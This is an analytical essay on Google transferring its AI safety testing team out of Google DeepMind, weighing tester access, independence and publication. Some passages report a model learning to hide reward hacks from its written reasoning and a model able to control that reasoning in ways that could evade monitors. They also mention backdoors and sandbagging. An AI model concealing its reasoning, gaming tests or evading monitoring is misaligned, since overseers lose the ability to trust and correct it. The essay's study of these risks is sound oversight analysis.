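Writing about the older documents in the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz credited Google with publishing its results promptly but found it "disappointing how little we know about external testing", and could not understand why Google did not name the institutions involved. The progress report that followed in February names four of them. In the Argon report, Google discusses independent external testing separately for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, and covers its work with other third parties in its own section. Google therefore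 continued to report on external testing after the transfer.

Changes in the names on Google's own announcements are harder to interpret. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that King, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan, all of Google DeepMind, jointly announced version 3.0 of the framework in September 2025. The post on Argon's safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), does not carry King's name. There is no strong reason to expect the same names on both posts, since the first announced a policy and the second described a particular model, though a reader who already suspected that Google had sidelined the team might take King's absence as confirmation.

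On paper, the report published after the transfer is at least as broad as the one before it and in some respects more thorough. This counts against the most pessimistic prediction, that Google would quickly stop testing for severe risks or writing about them. It is much weaker evidence about the fears staff actually expressed, for several reasons.

The most serious problem is timing. Google gave Argon to cybersecurity defenders on 30 September, two weeks before the general release (Riley, 2026, *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*). By then the team would have been in global affairs for a month at most. Its members must have designed many of the tests, and probably run some, while they still worked alongside the developers. If the move erodes their knowledge of how Google trains its models, the effects should appear in later models, after their contacts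 have left and their tests have become outdated.

Other changes between the two reports could each have made the later one longer, even if the transfer had done some damage. Google revised its framework in April 2026, and the tracked levels and the merged treatment of misalignment come from that revision. Argon is a more capable model, which gives testers more to examine. Legal duties to test and report also grew. Comparing only one model from before the move with one from after can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the transfer.

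A report also cannot reveal a danger that the testers never looked for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model that turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from people who monitor it. Cheng writes that nobody knew about it when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. Even complete and honest safety documents could therefore have missed it. Staff feared this kind of failure when they spoke of asking the wrong research questions, and comparing published reports is very unlikely to reveal it.

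### The penalty on written reasoning

The October documents included at least one finding unfavorable to Google. Dragan and Popa disclosed that in one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning that Gemini models write out before they answer. People or other programs can check this reasoning for signs of trouble. Google tries to avoid penalizing it because a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut may learn to keep taking it without mentioning it.

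Google was studying reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the test that checks its code. In the passage of the Argon report that Cheng quotes, words associated with such hacks became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This comparison supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often.

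The result matters for Google's own safeguards because the company's framework gives monitoring of a model's reasoning as an example of a protection it could add when staff use a model for risky internal work. This monitoring is much less useful if training has taught the model to leave the incriminating parts out of its reasoning.

Google deserves some credit for publishing this, but the transferred team probably does not. The finding appears in the report's section on loss of control, which is outside the known duties of King's team. It more likely came from the groups working on model behaviour, which Daily News expected to stay in Google DeepMind. The admission also carried fairly little risk for Google, because it concerned a small run that the company says was "not part of any production model", and it supported the existing policy of not penalising written reasoning. Publishing a CBRN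 result that forced Google to postpone a launch would be far riskier for the company.

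## Access to developers and the ability to detect threats

The finding about penalised reasoning depended on access that few testers have. Google's researchers could read what the model wrote throughout a training run and compare it with a second run. A tester with only the finished model might have seen little incriminating reasoning and taken that as a good sign.

The access that members of the AI responsibility team feared losing comes in several kinds, which expose different threats. Most published research concerns outside evaluators, who usually get far less access than a company's own employees, so it is a better guide to what each kind of access is useful for than to what King's team stood to lose.

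### What testers miss without each kind of access

With black-box access, the lowest level, testers can only send prompts to the finished model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. Testers can easily repeat their queries, and the answers show how the system would behave in practice. Black-box tests can catch a model that readily explains how to make a toxin, but they are much less reliable for finding backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Casper, Kolt and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that there are too many possible inputs to search, so testers have to guess which ones are relevant.

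Safeguards can hide a model's dangerous abilities from testers. If a model declines to help with a pathogen, testers cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. They therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for permission to switch off the filters around the model. Otherwise, they may miss abilities that a determined user could reach by bypassing the safeguards. They also ask to see the model's written reasoning, which may show that it could have answered but did not. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include all of this in the lowest of the three levels of access they propose for outside evaluators.

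Checkpoints from different stages of training help testers find out when an ability or habit appeared. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, used such checkpoints to learn where Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from. The researchers took a version that had completed only pretraining, the first stage, and gave it supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Contrary to their expectations, they concluded that these two stages together seemed to cause most of the safety-related properties, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. Someone who sees only the final version cannot run this experiment and may watch the wrong stage of training for signs of trouble.

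Testers with access to a model's weights can train it a little further to see whether a dangerous skill surfaces that no prompt has brought out. They can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer, for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. Without such tests, a dormant skill may stay hidden until someone steals the model or finds a way to retrain it. Charnock and colleagues report that the deepest methods had exposed harmful behaviour in openly available models, but that by January 2026 outside evaluators had not tried them on closed ones. King's team could in principle use them more easily, because the weights would never leave Google.

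With more computing power, testers can find rarer failures. If a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question once in every 1,000 attempts, a team that tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would need about 3,000 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. An attacker who automates the attempts will probably succeed eventually. Short deadlines also limit what testers can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who get three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, and the outside evaluators of two of Anthropic's Claude models got only one week.

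Knowing how developers trained a model and what they plan to do next helps earlier, when testers decide what to test. This knowledge includes which hazardous subjects the training data covered, how much hazardous material got past the filters, which tools the model will have, and what the developers' own tests found. Casper and colleagues add that evaluators who know about shortcuts taken during development know better where to look for problems.

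Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a tester who knows everything about the training data will still struggle to find a backdoor by sending prompts.

### Formal access and everyday contact

King's assurances could cover everything described so far, because a company can hand over a model, a document or computing time on request. But the staff's fear of losing sight of the developers' work was probably partly about what colleagues tell one another as they work, such as that a training run has gone strangely or that the developers have dropped the plan described in the documentation. Testers can ask for a record of such things only if they know or guess that something has happened.

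The clearest recorded case of poor contact between testers and developers weakening a test comes from another company, Anthropic. METR, a research organisation then called ARC Evals, tested Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. In a statement that Casper and colleagues quote, Anthropic said it could have helped METR identify more worrying behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Anthropic explained that getting a model to perform near its limits is a hard research problem, and that most people who are good at it work for AI companies.

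This supports the staff's general point that testers do better work when in contact with developers, but it does not quite match their fear. Anthropic called METR's approach clever and well designed, so the problem was less the choice of questions than getting the model to show what it could do. METR was also a separate organisation, whereas members of King's team can presumably still call former colleagues in the laboratory.

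There is also evidence that working near developers is not enough to detect threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusual control over its visible reasoning went unnoticed when Google released the model, even though King's team was still in the laboratory, but looking for that ability was probably another group's job. The interpretability team's surprise about its own company's model suggests that people who work near the developers can be wrong about what the training does. Testers who rely on developers' hunches may miss the same things the developers do. Contact can also harm the tests if developers learn the questions in advance.

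The staff's argument is more convincing for some threats than for others. Specialists already know the main routes to a chemical weapon, so they can test a model for these from any division if they have the right version of the model and enough computing power. Everyday contact with developers is more valuable for finding abilities nobody has thought to list, and for recognising when an update is big enough to need a full assessment. It is probably least important for the studies of chatbot users.

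None of the accounts of the transfer specifies whether the team's members will keep their current desks, their places in the developers' meetings or their access to records of experiments. A new manager does not automatically end any of these. The team is more likely to lose access gradually, as the developers its testers know leave or change projects and are replaced by people who have never worked with them.

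### The April 2024 move

Google once made much the same argument as the staff for keeping responsibility researchers close to developers. When it moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind in April 2024, Pichai told employees that changing how these teams worked "at crucial points in the development cycle" would strengthen "the feedback loop between models, products, and users". According to uktech.news' *Google to merge Responsible AI with DeepMind team*, the researchers would work directly with the teams building products such as Gemini.

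Google's reasoning should apply to anyone who does similar work, not only to the researchers it moved. It applies well to the CBRN testers, who work on unreleased models and have to fit their tests into the development cycle, but less well to the people who study chatbot users. Even in 2024 Google did not believe all such staff belonged beside the developers, since it sent some to Trust and Safety. If Trust and Safety is still part of global affairs, researchers who study users may learn more there, from colleagues who deal with abuse of Google's products, than they did in the laboratory.

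Google also changed its procedures, publishing its first Frontier Safety Framework a month after the move. Until then, sitting near the developers may have been the most practical way for testers to hear about a new model in time. A company with an established testing procedure might need that closeness less. This would be a reasonable defence of the transfer, but Google has not made it publicly.

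Neither announcement is strong evidence about what works, because companies usually present reorganisations they have already decided on favourably, and Google cited no measured results in either case. Google has also not explained why it valued contact with the developers less in 2026 than it had two years earlier. This looks like a reversal for the CBRN testers, but the transfer of the whole team does not clearly contradict the earlier policy.

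### Guaranteeing access in writing

A defender of the transfer could reply that access need not depend on the reporting line. Internal auditors work for a company but outside the departments they examine. Professional standards nevertheless expect them to have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems, property and personnel they need, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The paper warns that auditors with restricted access can assess only what a policy intends, not whether it is effective. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessments of AI companies, likewise includes "deep, secure, and timely access to information and resources" among its principles. If auditors can get this access from another department, a team of testers could in principle get it too.

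Google already has, or is hiring, people to write rules of this kind. In Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind*, a job advertisement, the duties include defining "auditor criteria, access protocols" for external oversight. No equivalent rules for King's team are public. The levels of access that Charnock and colleagues propose for outsiders, together with the auditing standards, suggest what a serious set would contain:

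1. The team receives checkpoints at fixed stages of training, a helpful-only version and the model's unedited reasoning. It may also fine-tune the model and inspect its activations.
2. Before each major training run, the developers tell the team which data, tools and training methods are new. They also share the results of their own tests, including any that conflict.
3. The team gets at least 20 working days with a nearly final model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers this an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. If the developers then change the model substantially, the team gets time to repeat the affected tests.
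4. Google reserves a fixed amount of computing power for the tests, and the Gemini developers cannot reclaim it when they fall behind schedule.
5. Members of the team may attend planning meetings and question any developer, and one named developer is responsible for helping them.
6. If the developers refuse a request, someone senior to both divisions settles the dispute within a few days. The model does not launch in the meantime.

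The last rule is essential because King cannot give orders to Kavukcuoglu's developers from global affairs, and there is no sign that Walker can either. King's promise of access therefore depends on Kavukcuoglu's cooperation unless Pichai backs it.

Global affairs may also have its own reason to avoid putting detailed rules in writing, since they could complicate Google's lobbying. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. If Google now wrote that its own testers needed the weights and training plans, regulators could ask why outside evaluators should get less access. There is no evidence that this has influenced what Google promised the team.

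Even well-written rules would replace only part of what people learn from everyday contact. A developer required to answer testers' questions may still not mention a worry nobody asked about. Google could get closer to the old arrangement by seconding some testers to the Gemini teams while they continued to report to King. But this would restore some of the developers' influence over the testers, and Casper and colleagues warn that an audit loses its independence if developers can influence it arbitrarily.

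### A worked example

A simple calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. A threat is caught only if testers ask the right question, the test gives a valid result, and someone acts on it. Let *q* be the chance of the first, *v* the chance of the second given the first, and *a* the chance of the third given the other two. The chance of catching the threat is then *q* × *v* × *a*. The numbers used for these chances are invented for illustration and are not estimates of how well Google's team performs.

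| Case | *q* (right question) | *v* (valid result) | *a* (action) | Chance of catching the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's fear, before the move | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Staff's fear, after the move | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| The same, with certain action | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| Google's hope, before the move | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Google's hope, after the move | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

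In the staff's case, distance from the developers makes the team worse at choosing questions, which lowers the chance of catching a threat from 0.65 to 0.50. Even if Google acted on every valid result, the chance would recover only to 0.56, because the company cannot act on a danger that nobody tested for.

Google's case starts from a different problem: the team asks good questions in the laboratory, but managers ignore three in ten of its valid findings. In global affairs, the team loses contact with developers and asks slightly worse questions, but it has more influence, so the company acts on nine findings in ten. Overall, the move raises the chance of catching a threat from 0.50 to 0.58.

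If *v* stays the same, the move helps whenever the product of *q* and *a* rises. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.7, *a* has to rise by more than 29% to compensate, which is possible only if *a* started below about 0.78. A transfer that badly damages the team's knowledge can therefore help only if Google was previously ignoring many of the team's findings. Google's loss of knowledge is smaller, so the move helps as long as *a* rises from 0.7 to at least 0.79.

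METR's experience suggests that *v* could fall too, if testers lose the developers' help in getting full performance out of a model. In Google's case, a drop in *v* from 0.8 to 0.7 would bring the chance of catching a threat back down to 0.50, eliminating the gain.

The example also treats all threats alike. After the move, *q* might hardly change for a well-known route to a toxin but fall sharply for an ability nobody expected. The average across all threats could then stay high even if the team became much worse at noticing new ones. The calculation also leaves out other testers, inside or outside Google, who might catch what King's team missed.

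Google's public statement was mainly about the team's access to developers, while the staff's worry about research questions concerned the team's ability to detect threats. Both claims could be true, and nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger.

Google could estimate some of them. To measure *a*, it could count how many of the team's past findings led to a new safeguard or a delayed release. To measure *q*, developers could secretly train an unusual but harmless ability into a test model and see whether the team thought to look for it. Google would need to repeat the test for several years, since the team's knowledge of the developers' work would probably fade slowly.

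## Independence from developers and from lobbyists

Whether Google acts on a valid finding depends partly on who has power over the people reporting it. A manager who sets a tester's pay can discourage unwelcome results without altering a single test. When members of the AI responsibility team said that the transfer threatened their independence, they were making a claim about who can do what to the team. Someone with access to Google's records could check five things:

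| Question | In Google DeepMind | In global affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the team's budget, pay and promotions? | The laboratory's managers | The division's managers, though King said that staff numbers and computing power would hold |
| Who chooses what the team studies? | Not public | Not public; King said that the focus would stay the same |
| Who may alter a report before others read it? | Not public | Not public |
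| Can the team take a finding over its manager's head? | King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council | Not public; she may have lost that seat |
| Who can delay a release? | The laboratory's Launch Review forum | Probably the same forum |

Under the plan Google announced, only the answer on budget and pay definitely changes. The other answers may have changed too, but Google has published too little about the old or new arrangement for outsiders to tell. An unsympathetic manager could probably do the most harm by influencing which questions the team studies or by editing its reports, because if a test is never run, there are no results to debate.

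In the laboratory, the responsibility team answered to the people who build Gemini but was some distance from the lobbyists, unless it already belonged to Tom Lue's policy and safety group. In global affairs it is further from the developers and, as DIGITIMES put it, closer to "companywide lobbying and public policy". It has never been independent of Google as a whole, which pays its members, owns the models they test and could move all 90 of them to another division against the wishes of some.

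### The three lines model

Corporate auditors have worked on this problem for decades. Their professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), publishes a Three Lines Model that divides responsibility for risk. The first line is the managers and staff who make the product and own its risks. The second is specialists, such as compliance officers, who help and challenge the first line. The third is internal auditors. They check whether everyone else is managing risk properly, and they report to the board of directors.

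The IIA tightened its rule on reporting to the board in the 2020 version of its Three Lines Model, which removed an ambiguous layer of "senior management" between the auditors and the board (Chartered IIA, *Explained*). It revised the model again in July 2026 but kept its structure. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) writes that reporting to the board helps auditors raise problems "without undue influence", and that auditors must not take management decisions. Under IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* (2026), a company needs safeguards to protect the auditors' independence if the head of internal audit takes on specialist risk duties. So a company could not make its testers independent in the IIA's sense just by calling them auditors.

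*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could apply the model. Researchers and product managers would be responsible for managing the risks, while risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff would support and challenge them. King's team tests what the developers build and advises on safeguards, so it appears to do the work of the second group, although Google has not described it in these terms. The IIA counts such specialists as part of management. Its rule on reporting to the board applies only to internal auditors, so King's team would not have broken it in either division.

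Schuett's advice on where to put the specialists is less favorable to Google. He notes that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk, and suggests that companies generally avoid giving them that job. He suggests that a large technology company instead expand the duties of its existing risk management team, under a chief risk officer. If Google followed this advice, neither the laboratory's safety researchers nor its policy staff would have the formal job of challenging developers.

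He also collects criticisms of the model, and these support both sides of the dispute at Google. Specialists who work too closely with profit-seeking colleagues can adopt their tolerance for risk, which is a reason to move testers out of the laboratory. But specialists may also not realise that they see only what product staff choose to show them, and King's team feared something similar would happen after the move.

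In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation followed the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. However, perceived risk is a poor measure of actual risk, and findings from such companies may not apply to AI laboratories. It is therefore better to use the model as a list of sensible questions than to rely on it to reduce risk.

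*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) makes a fuller case for the auditors. Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about risk mainly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. An internal auditor could tell the board how far to trust a test of a model's biological weapons risk without repeating it. The auditor would examine how the company chose its tests, whether anyone had played down a worrying result, and whether the company was following its own safety policy. Schuett worries especially about promises to pause development, because a pause costs so much that everyone has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. He concedes that auditors slow companies down, that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

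Google may be able to build on an existing internal audit team. Schuett noted in 2022 that Alphabet seemed to have one, though he thought that such teams at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society. No public document shows whether Alphabet's auditors have ever examined the Gemini safety tests.

A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compares what such auditors might examine. Auditing the models themselves requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly because developers release major models roughly every 110 days. Auditing governance, which includes release decisions, escalation procedures and powers to override a safety control, costs less and stays useful for longer. A governance audit would be enough for the dispute over King's team, since Alphabet's auditors could answer all five questions in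 the table by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing Gemini. The European Union's code of practice, which Google has signed, already requires companies to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage severe risks and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets companies choose who does the assessment.

### Effective challenge in banks

American bank regulators have put less weight on organisational structure. Banks use statistical models to estimate loan losses, among other things, and a flawed model can lose them a lot of money. In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, therefore called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The regulators said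 this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The people who check a model should generally have no stake in whether it passes. They should have explicit authority to challenge its developers and take findings to more senior managers, and their boss should have enough standing to get problems fixed.

The regulators considered separate reporting lines helpful, but wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes". They suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model or limited its use because of what the checkers found. They also recommended tying the checkers' pay to the quality of their reviews.

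On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance, often known as SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge and defines it by expertise, independence and organisational standing. The new guidance is less strict because it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing, so it would not cover a bank's use of Gemini.

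According to the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", which Google's defenders could cite with some justification. But the agencies also give misaligned incentives between the reporting lines of developers and checkers as an example of a conflict of interest, so they evidently still think structure can cause harm.

The transfer has mixed effects when judged by the bankers' three conditions. The team keeps its competence, at least at first. Its incentives improve in one respect, since its managers will no longer be building the model. Its influence is unknown. The number of its findings that Google has acted on would be a better measure of the team's independence than its place on the organisation chart.

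### The Columbia recommendation

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its report that August that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam. Engineers had had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove that it was safe. NASA's safety staff were also funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

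The board recommended an independent technical authority inside NASA. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

At Google, this would mean that King's team decided whether a test result had crossed an alert threshold, and that the Gemini developers could not move the threshold without the team's consent. The team's funding would come from Pichai's office. Such a team could sit almost anywhere in the company, because its independence would come from its powers and its funding. The transfer, as announced, gives the team none of those powers. It does take the team's budget away from the people with a launch schedule, which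 is part of what the board wanted, but it gives the budget to a division with a different interest in the results.

The comparison has limits. NASA had detailed engineering requirements for the authority to own, whereas testers still disagree about how much help with a pathogen counts as serious. The record since 2003 is also weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA adopted a version of it, and the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. But NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights through Columbia's last, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights with no reform would have been about two in three.

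### Managers who have to ship Gemini

The best argument for the transfer is that moving the testers to another division removes them from the authority of the laboratory's managers. Those managers are judged on releasing Gemini, so they will sometimes pressure the people whose tests could stop a release.

Good evidence supports the claim about what managers are judged on, including Sergey Brin's calls for the laboratory to move faster. AFP's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, was its chief AI architect, so he has spent his recent career building the product. Google has not published anyone's bonus terms, but a late Gemini model would be unlikely to help his career.

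No source gives an example of a manager at Google DeepMind pressuring the AI responsibility team. The claim that managers there sometimes would is based on experience elsewhere, including at NASA, and on how bank regulators and Schuett expect people with a product to release to behave. The claim is still reasonable, partly because the pressure need not involve dishonesty. A manager can ask for another review of an alarming result but not of a reassuring one, or give the testers a week when they need three.

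The last step in the objectors' argument is the weakest. The laboratory still supplies the model and apparently still makes the release decision, so the main change is that the person who decides on King's pay no longer has to explain a missed launch date. This is an improvement, and the objectors would have a stronger case if they acknowledged it.

The separation also has a drawback that its defenders tend to miss. When one executive oversees both the testers and the launch, an alarming finding can stall with that executive. When the testers and the launch are in different divisions, it can stall in two places, global affairs and the laboratory. Separation makes a cover-up harder only if the testers can send their findings straight to the people who approve the launch. If the testers have to go through their own managers first, separation may make a cover-up easier.

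### Managers who have to win political arguments

The argument against placing the team in global affairs is similar. Managers there are judged on political and legal outcomes, which an alarming test result can make worse, so they will sometimes influence what the team studies or what others get to read.

The claim about the managers clearly applies to lobbyists, but much less to compliance staff, whose job is to find violations before a regulator does. The claim about test results is easier to accept. If Google's own testers found that a Gemini model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, supporters of stricter laws would cite the finding for years.

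Google's defenders have a good reply to the claim about managers' behaviour, which is that a policy division has its own strong reasons to want accurate warnings. A lobbyist who wrongly assures legislators that a model is safe will find it hard to get another meeting. A chief legal officer can prevent a lawsuit only if they learn of the danger before a journalist reports it. In some ways a lawyer is also a better audience for bad news than a developer, who may take it as criticism.

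This reply shows why global affairs would want to know about a danger, but not that it would want a clear written record that others could read. A cautious lawyer may prefer to hear about a danger by telephone, or to put the analysis under legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, the federal judge in an advertising antitrust case against Google, wrote that the company's misuse of attorney-client privilege might well deserve sanctions. Her criticism concerned how Google handles internal documents that could hurt it, though the case did not involve AI safety.

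The published record could also become biased without anyone hiding anything. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in the 2011 guidance that people who use a model's results are less likely to question those that help them. Global affairs would be using King's results, and its staff might barely question a report that Gemini gives little help with pathogens, then ask twenty careful questions about one that finds the opposite. Even if every question were fair, the record would be too reassuring after several years. Managers might also be slow to fund a new kind of test if they expected legislators to make it compulsory once Google had shown that it was possible.

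The two kinds of pressure would therefore probably do different damage. Developers' managers want the launch to go ahead, and they press hardest in the final weeks. Political managers care less about the date, but may care about which questions the team asks and, long after the launch, how a report is worded. Global affairs is probably no worse than the laboratory at stopping a dangerous release, and may be somewhat better, but it is probably worse at letting people outside Google find out about the danger.

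### Ten days before a launch

In a hypothetical case, Google plans to launch a new Gemini model in ten days. The biology testers have given it planning problems that amateurs usually fail, and three specialists have graded its answers. Two think the model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The third thinks it leaves out practical steps that an amateur could not supply. Repeating the test properly would take six days, leaving four to add and check safeguards. Meanwhile, legislators are about to vote on a bill that would require companies to run tests like this one, and global affairs is lobbying against it, arguing that companies already test voluntarily.

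If the team reports to Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory head, he hears about the result the same day. He can assign engineers to the problem, free up computing power for the repeat test and postpone the launch on his own authority, and nobody else could respond so quickly. The bill hardly affects him, but he would have to explain another missed date. He might ask whether the third specialist could be right, and whether Google could launch on time with a stronger filter while the repeat test runs. These are sensible questions, but together they leave the testers having to prove that the model is dangerous, which is the position NASA's engineers were in. If he decides to launch, the testers have no other manager to appeal to.

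In global affairs, King's manager is not responsible for launching products. A lawyer would tend to delay, because if Google released the model and someone used it in an attack, the two specialists' warning would become evidence in court. But global affairs cannot postpone the launch on its own and would have to persuade Launch Review or Pichai.

Google could present the finding as proof that voluntary testing works. Supporters of the bill would answer that the next company might not bother to test, and that Google had come within ten days of launching. The safest course for the manager is to press for a delay, keep the report among the lawyers and say nothing until after the vote. That would protect the public from this model, but legislators would vote without knowing what the test had found.

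The situation would be worse if the manager had told a legislative committee the previous week that current models give no serious help with biological weapons. The manager would then very much welcome the third specialist's opinion, because it would let that statement stand. The manager could call the result preliminary and withhold it until the repeat test. The laboratory would launch on schedule and in good faith because it had not been told about the result.

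A committee of the board could settle these disputes. Directors can overrule both divisions and have no personal stake in the launch date or the bill, though they do have a duty to shareholders. But they may have no meeting scheduled within ten days, and few of them could judge which specialist is right. King would need a standing right to telephone the committee's chair. The directors could then ask what Google's written policy requires after such a result, who wants to depart from it, and why. They could ask this without knowing any biology, and an executive would find it awkward to answer badly. The arrangement would work for rare disputes, but if the committee had to hear every borderline result, it would soon rely on summaries written by the executives it was supposed to be checking.

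Suppose instead that a specialist firm or a government institute had produced the result. No Google manager could affect its graders' pay, and the bill would give it no reason to soften the finding. It would still depend on Google for access to the model and for time to repeat the test. A firm might also want another contract from Google, and its current one might limit whom it could warn. Google could reply that the evaluator had misunderstood the model, and with ten days left the evaluator would struggle to show otherwise. Unless a law or an agreement let the evaluator delay the launch, it could only advise, and in this case global affairs is trying to defeat such a law.

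None of the four arrangements is reliable by itself, but all of them would improve if Google committed in advance to postpone the launch after a result like this until the testers withdraw the result or the board overrules them in writing. Google could also send every such result to Launch Review, global affairs and the internal auditors at the same time, so that no single manager could hold it back. The laboratory would then have a reason to help repeat the test quickly, and global affairs would have much less chance to keep the result quiet.

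Some alarms would be false. If only one in five were real and each false one delayed a launch by six days, Google would lose 24 days for every dangerous launch it prevented. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already more than 24 days late by early August 2026.

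## Freedom to publish findings and to warn the public

Google can still delay a launch because of a finding it keeps internal, but legislators, rival laboratories and outside scientists cannot check that finding or act on it. Without seeing results, they also can't tell a careful testing programme from a careless one, because both end with the same announcement that a model is safe to release.

News of a danger can travel from the AI responsibility team by several routes, and different people control each of them:

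| Route | Who controls it | What it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Google's reviewers, who give or refuse permission to publish | A method or finding in detail, often months after the work |
| Safety report | Google, within its public pledges and the law | A summary of the tests on one model, usually around its launch |
| Internal escalation | The employee, then whichever manager receives the warning | Anything, but only to people inside Google |
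| Protected whistleblowing | The employee, within limits set by law | Certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, usually to a regulator |

King's assurance that external publication would remain important covers only research papers. Google could honour it in full and still publish safety reports that lack detail or ignore warnings from its staff.

### Papers and safety reports

Google DeepMind tightened its rules on research papers more than a year before the transfer. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic"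 papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the laboratory now releasing "the transformer papers", in which Google researchers described the design behind most modern chatbots.

Competition explains much of this. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that under the new rules, papers that might interest rivals went through a stricter review, and the laboratory barred some altogether, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays researchers' claims that the laboratory had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, a practice that competition does less to excuse. But it had also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so reviewers were not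 simply protecting Google's reputation.

A paper on Gemini's dangerous abilities could face all of these obstacles, because it would concern generative AI, contain details about Gemini and possibly embarrass Google. It is unclear whether any of the papers the laboratory held back came from King's team.

The 2025 rules weaken the objectors' premise that the team was freer in Google DeepMind, because the team would presumably have remained under those rules if it had stayed. Google has not announced who will review the team's papers after the move. If global affairs does, the reviewers might worry about regulators instead of competitors. The team would be worst off if it needed approval from both global affairs and Google DeepMind, which is quite likely for any paper that uses unreleased Gemini models, because Google DeepMind would want to protect its secrets.

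Google has made firmer promises about safety reports. At a 2024 summit co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, according to *Fortune* (2025). They also promised to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in the testing. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after a three-week delay, and it was only six pages long, which led British lawmakers to accuse the company of a breach of trust.

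Google's reports have been much fuller since. The lawmakers' complaint may or may not have contributed, but they could make it because Google had promised something specific enough to check. King's assurance, as made public, contains nothing that specific.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

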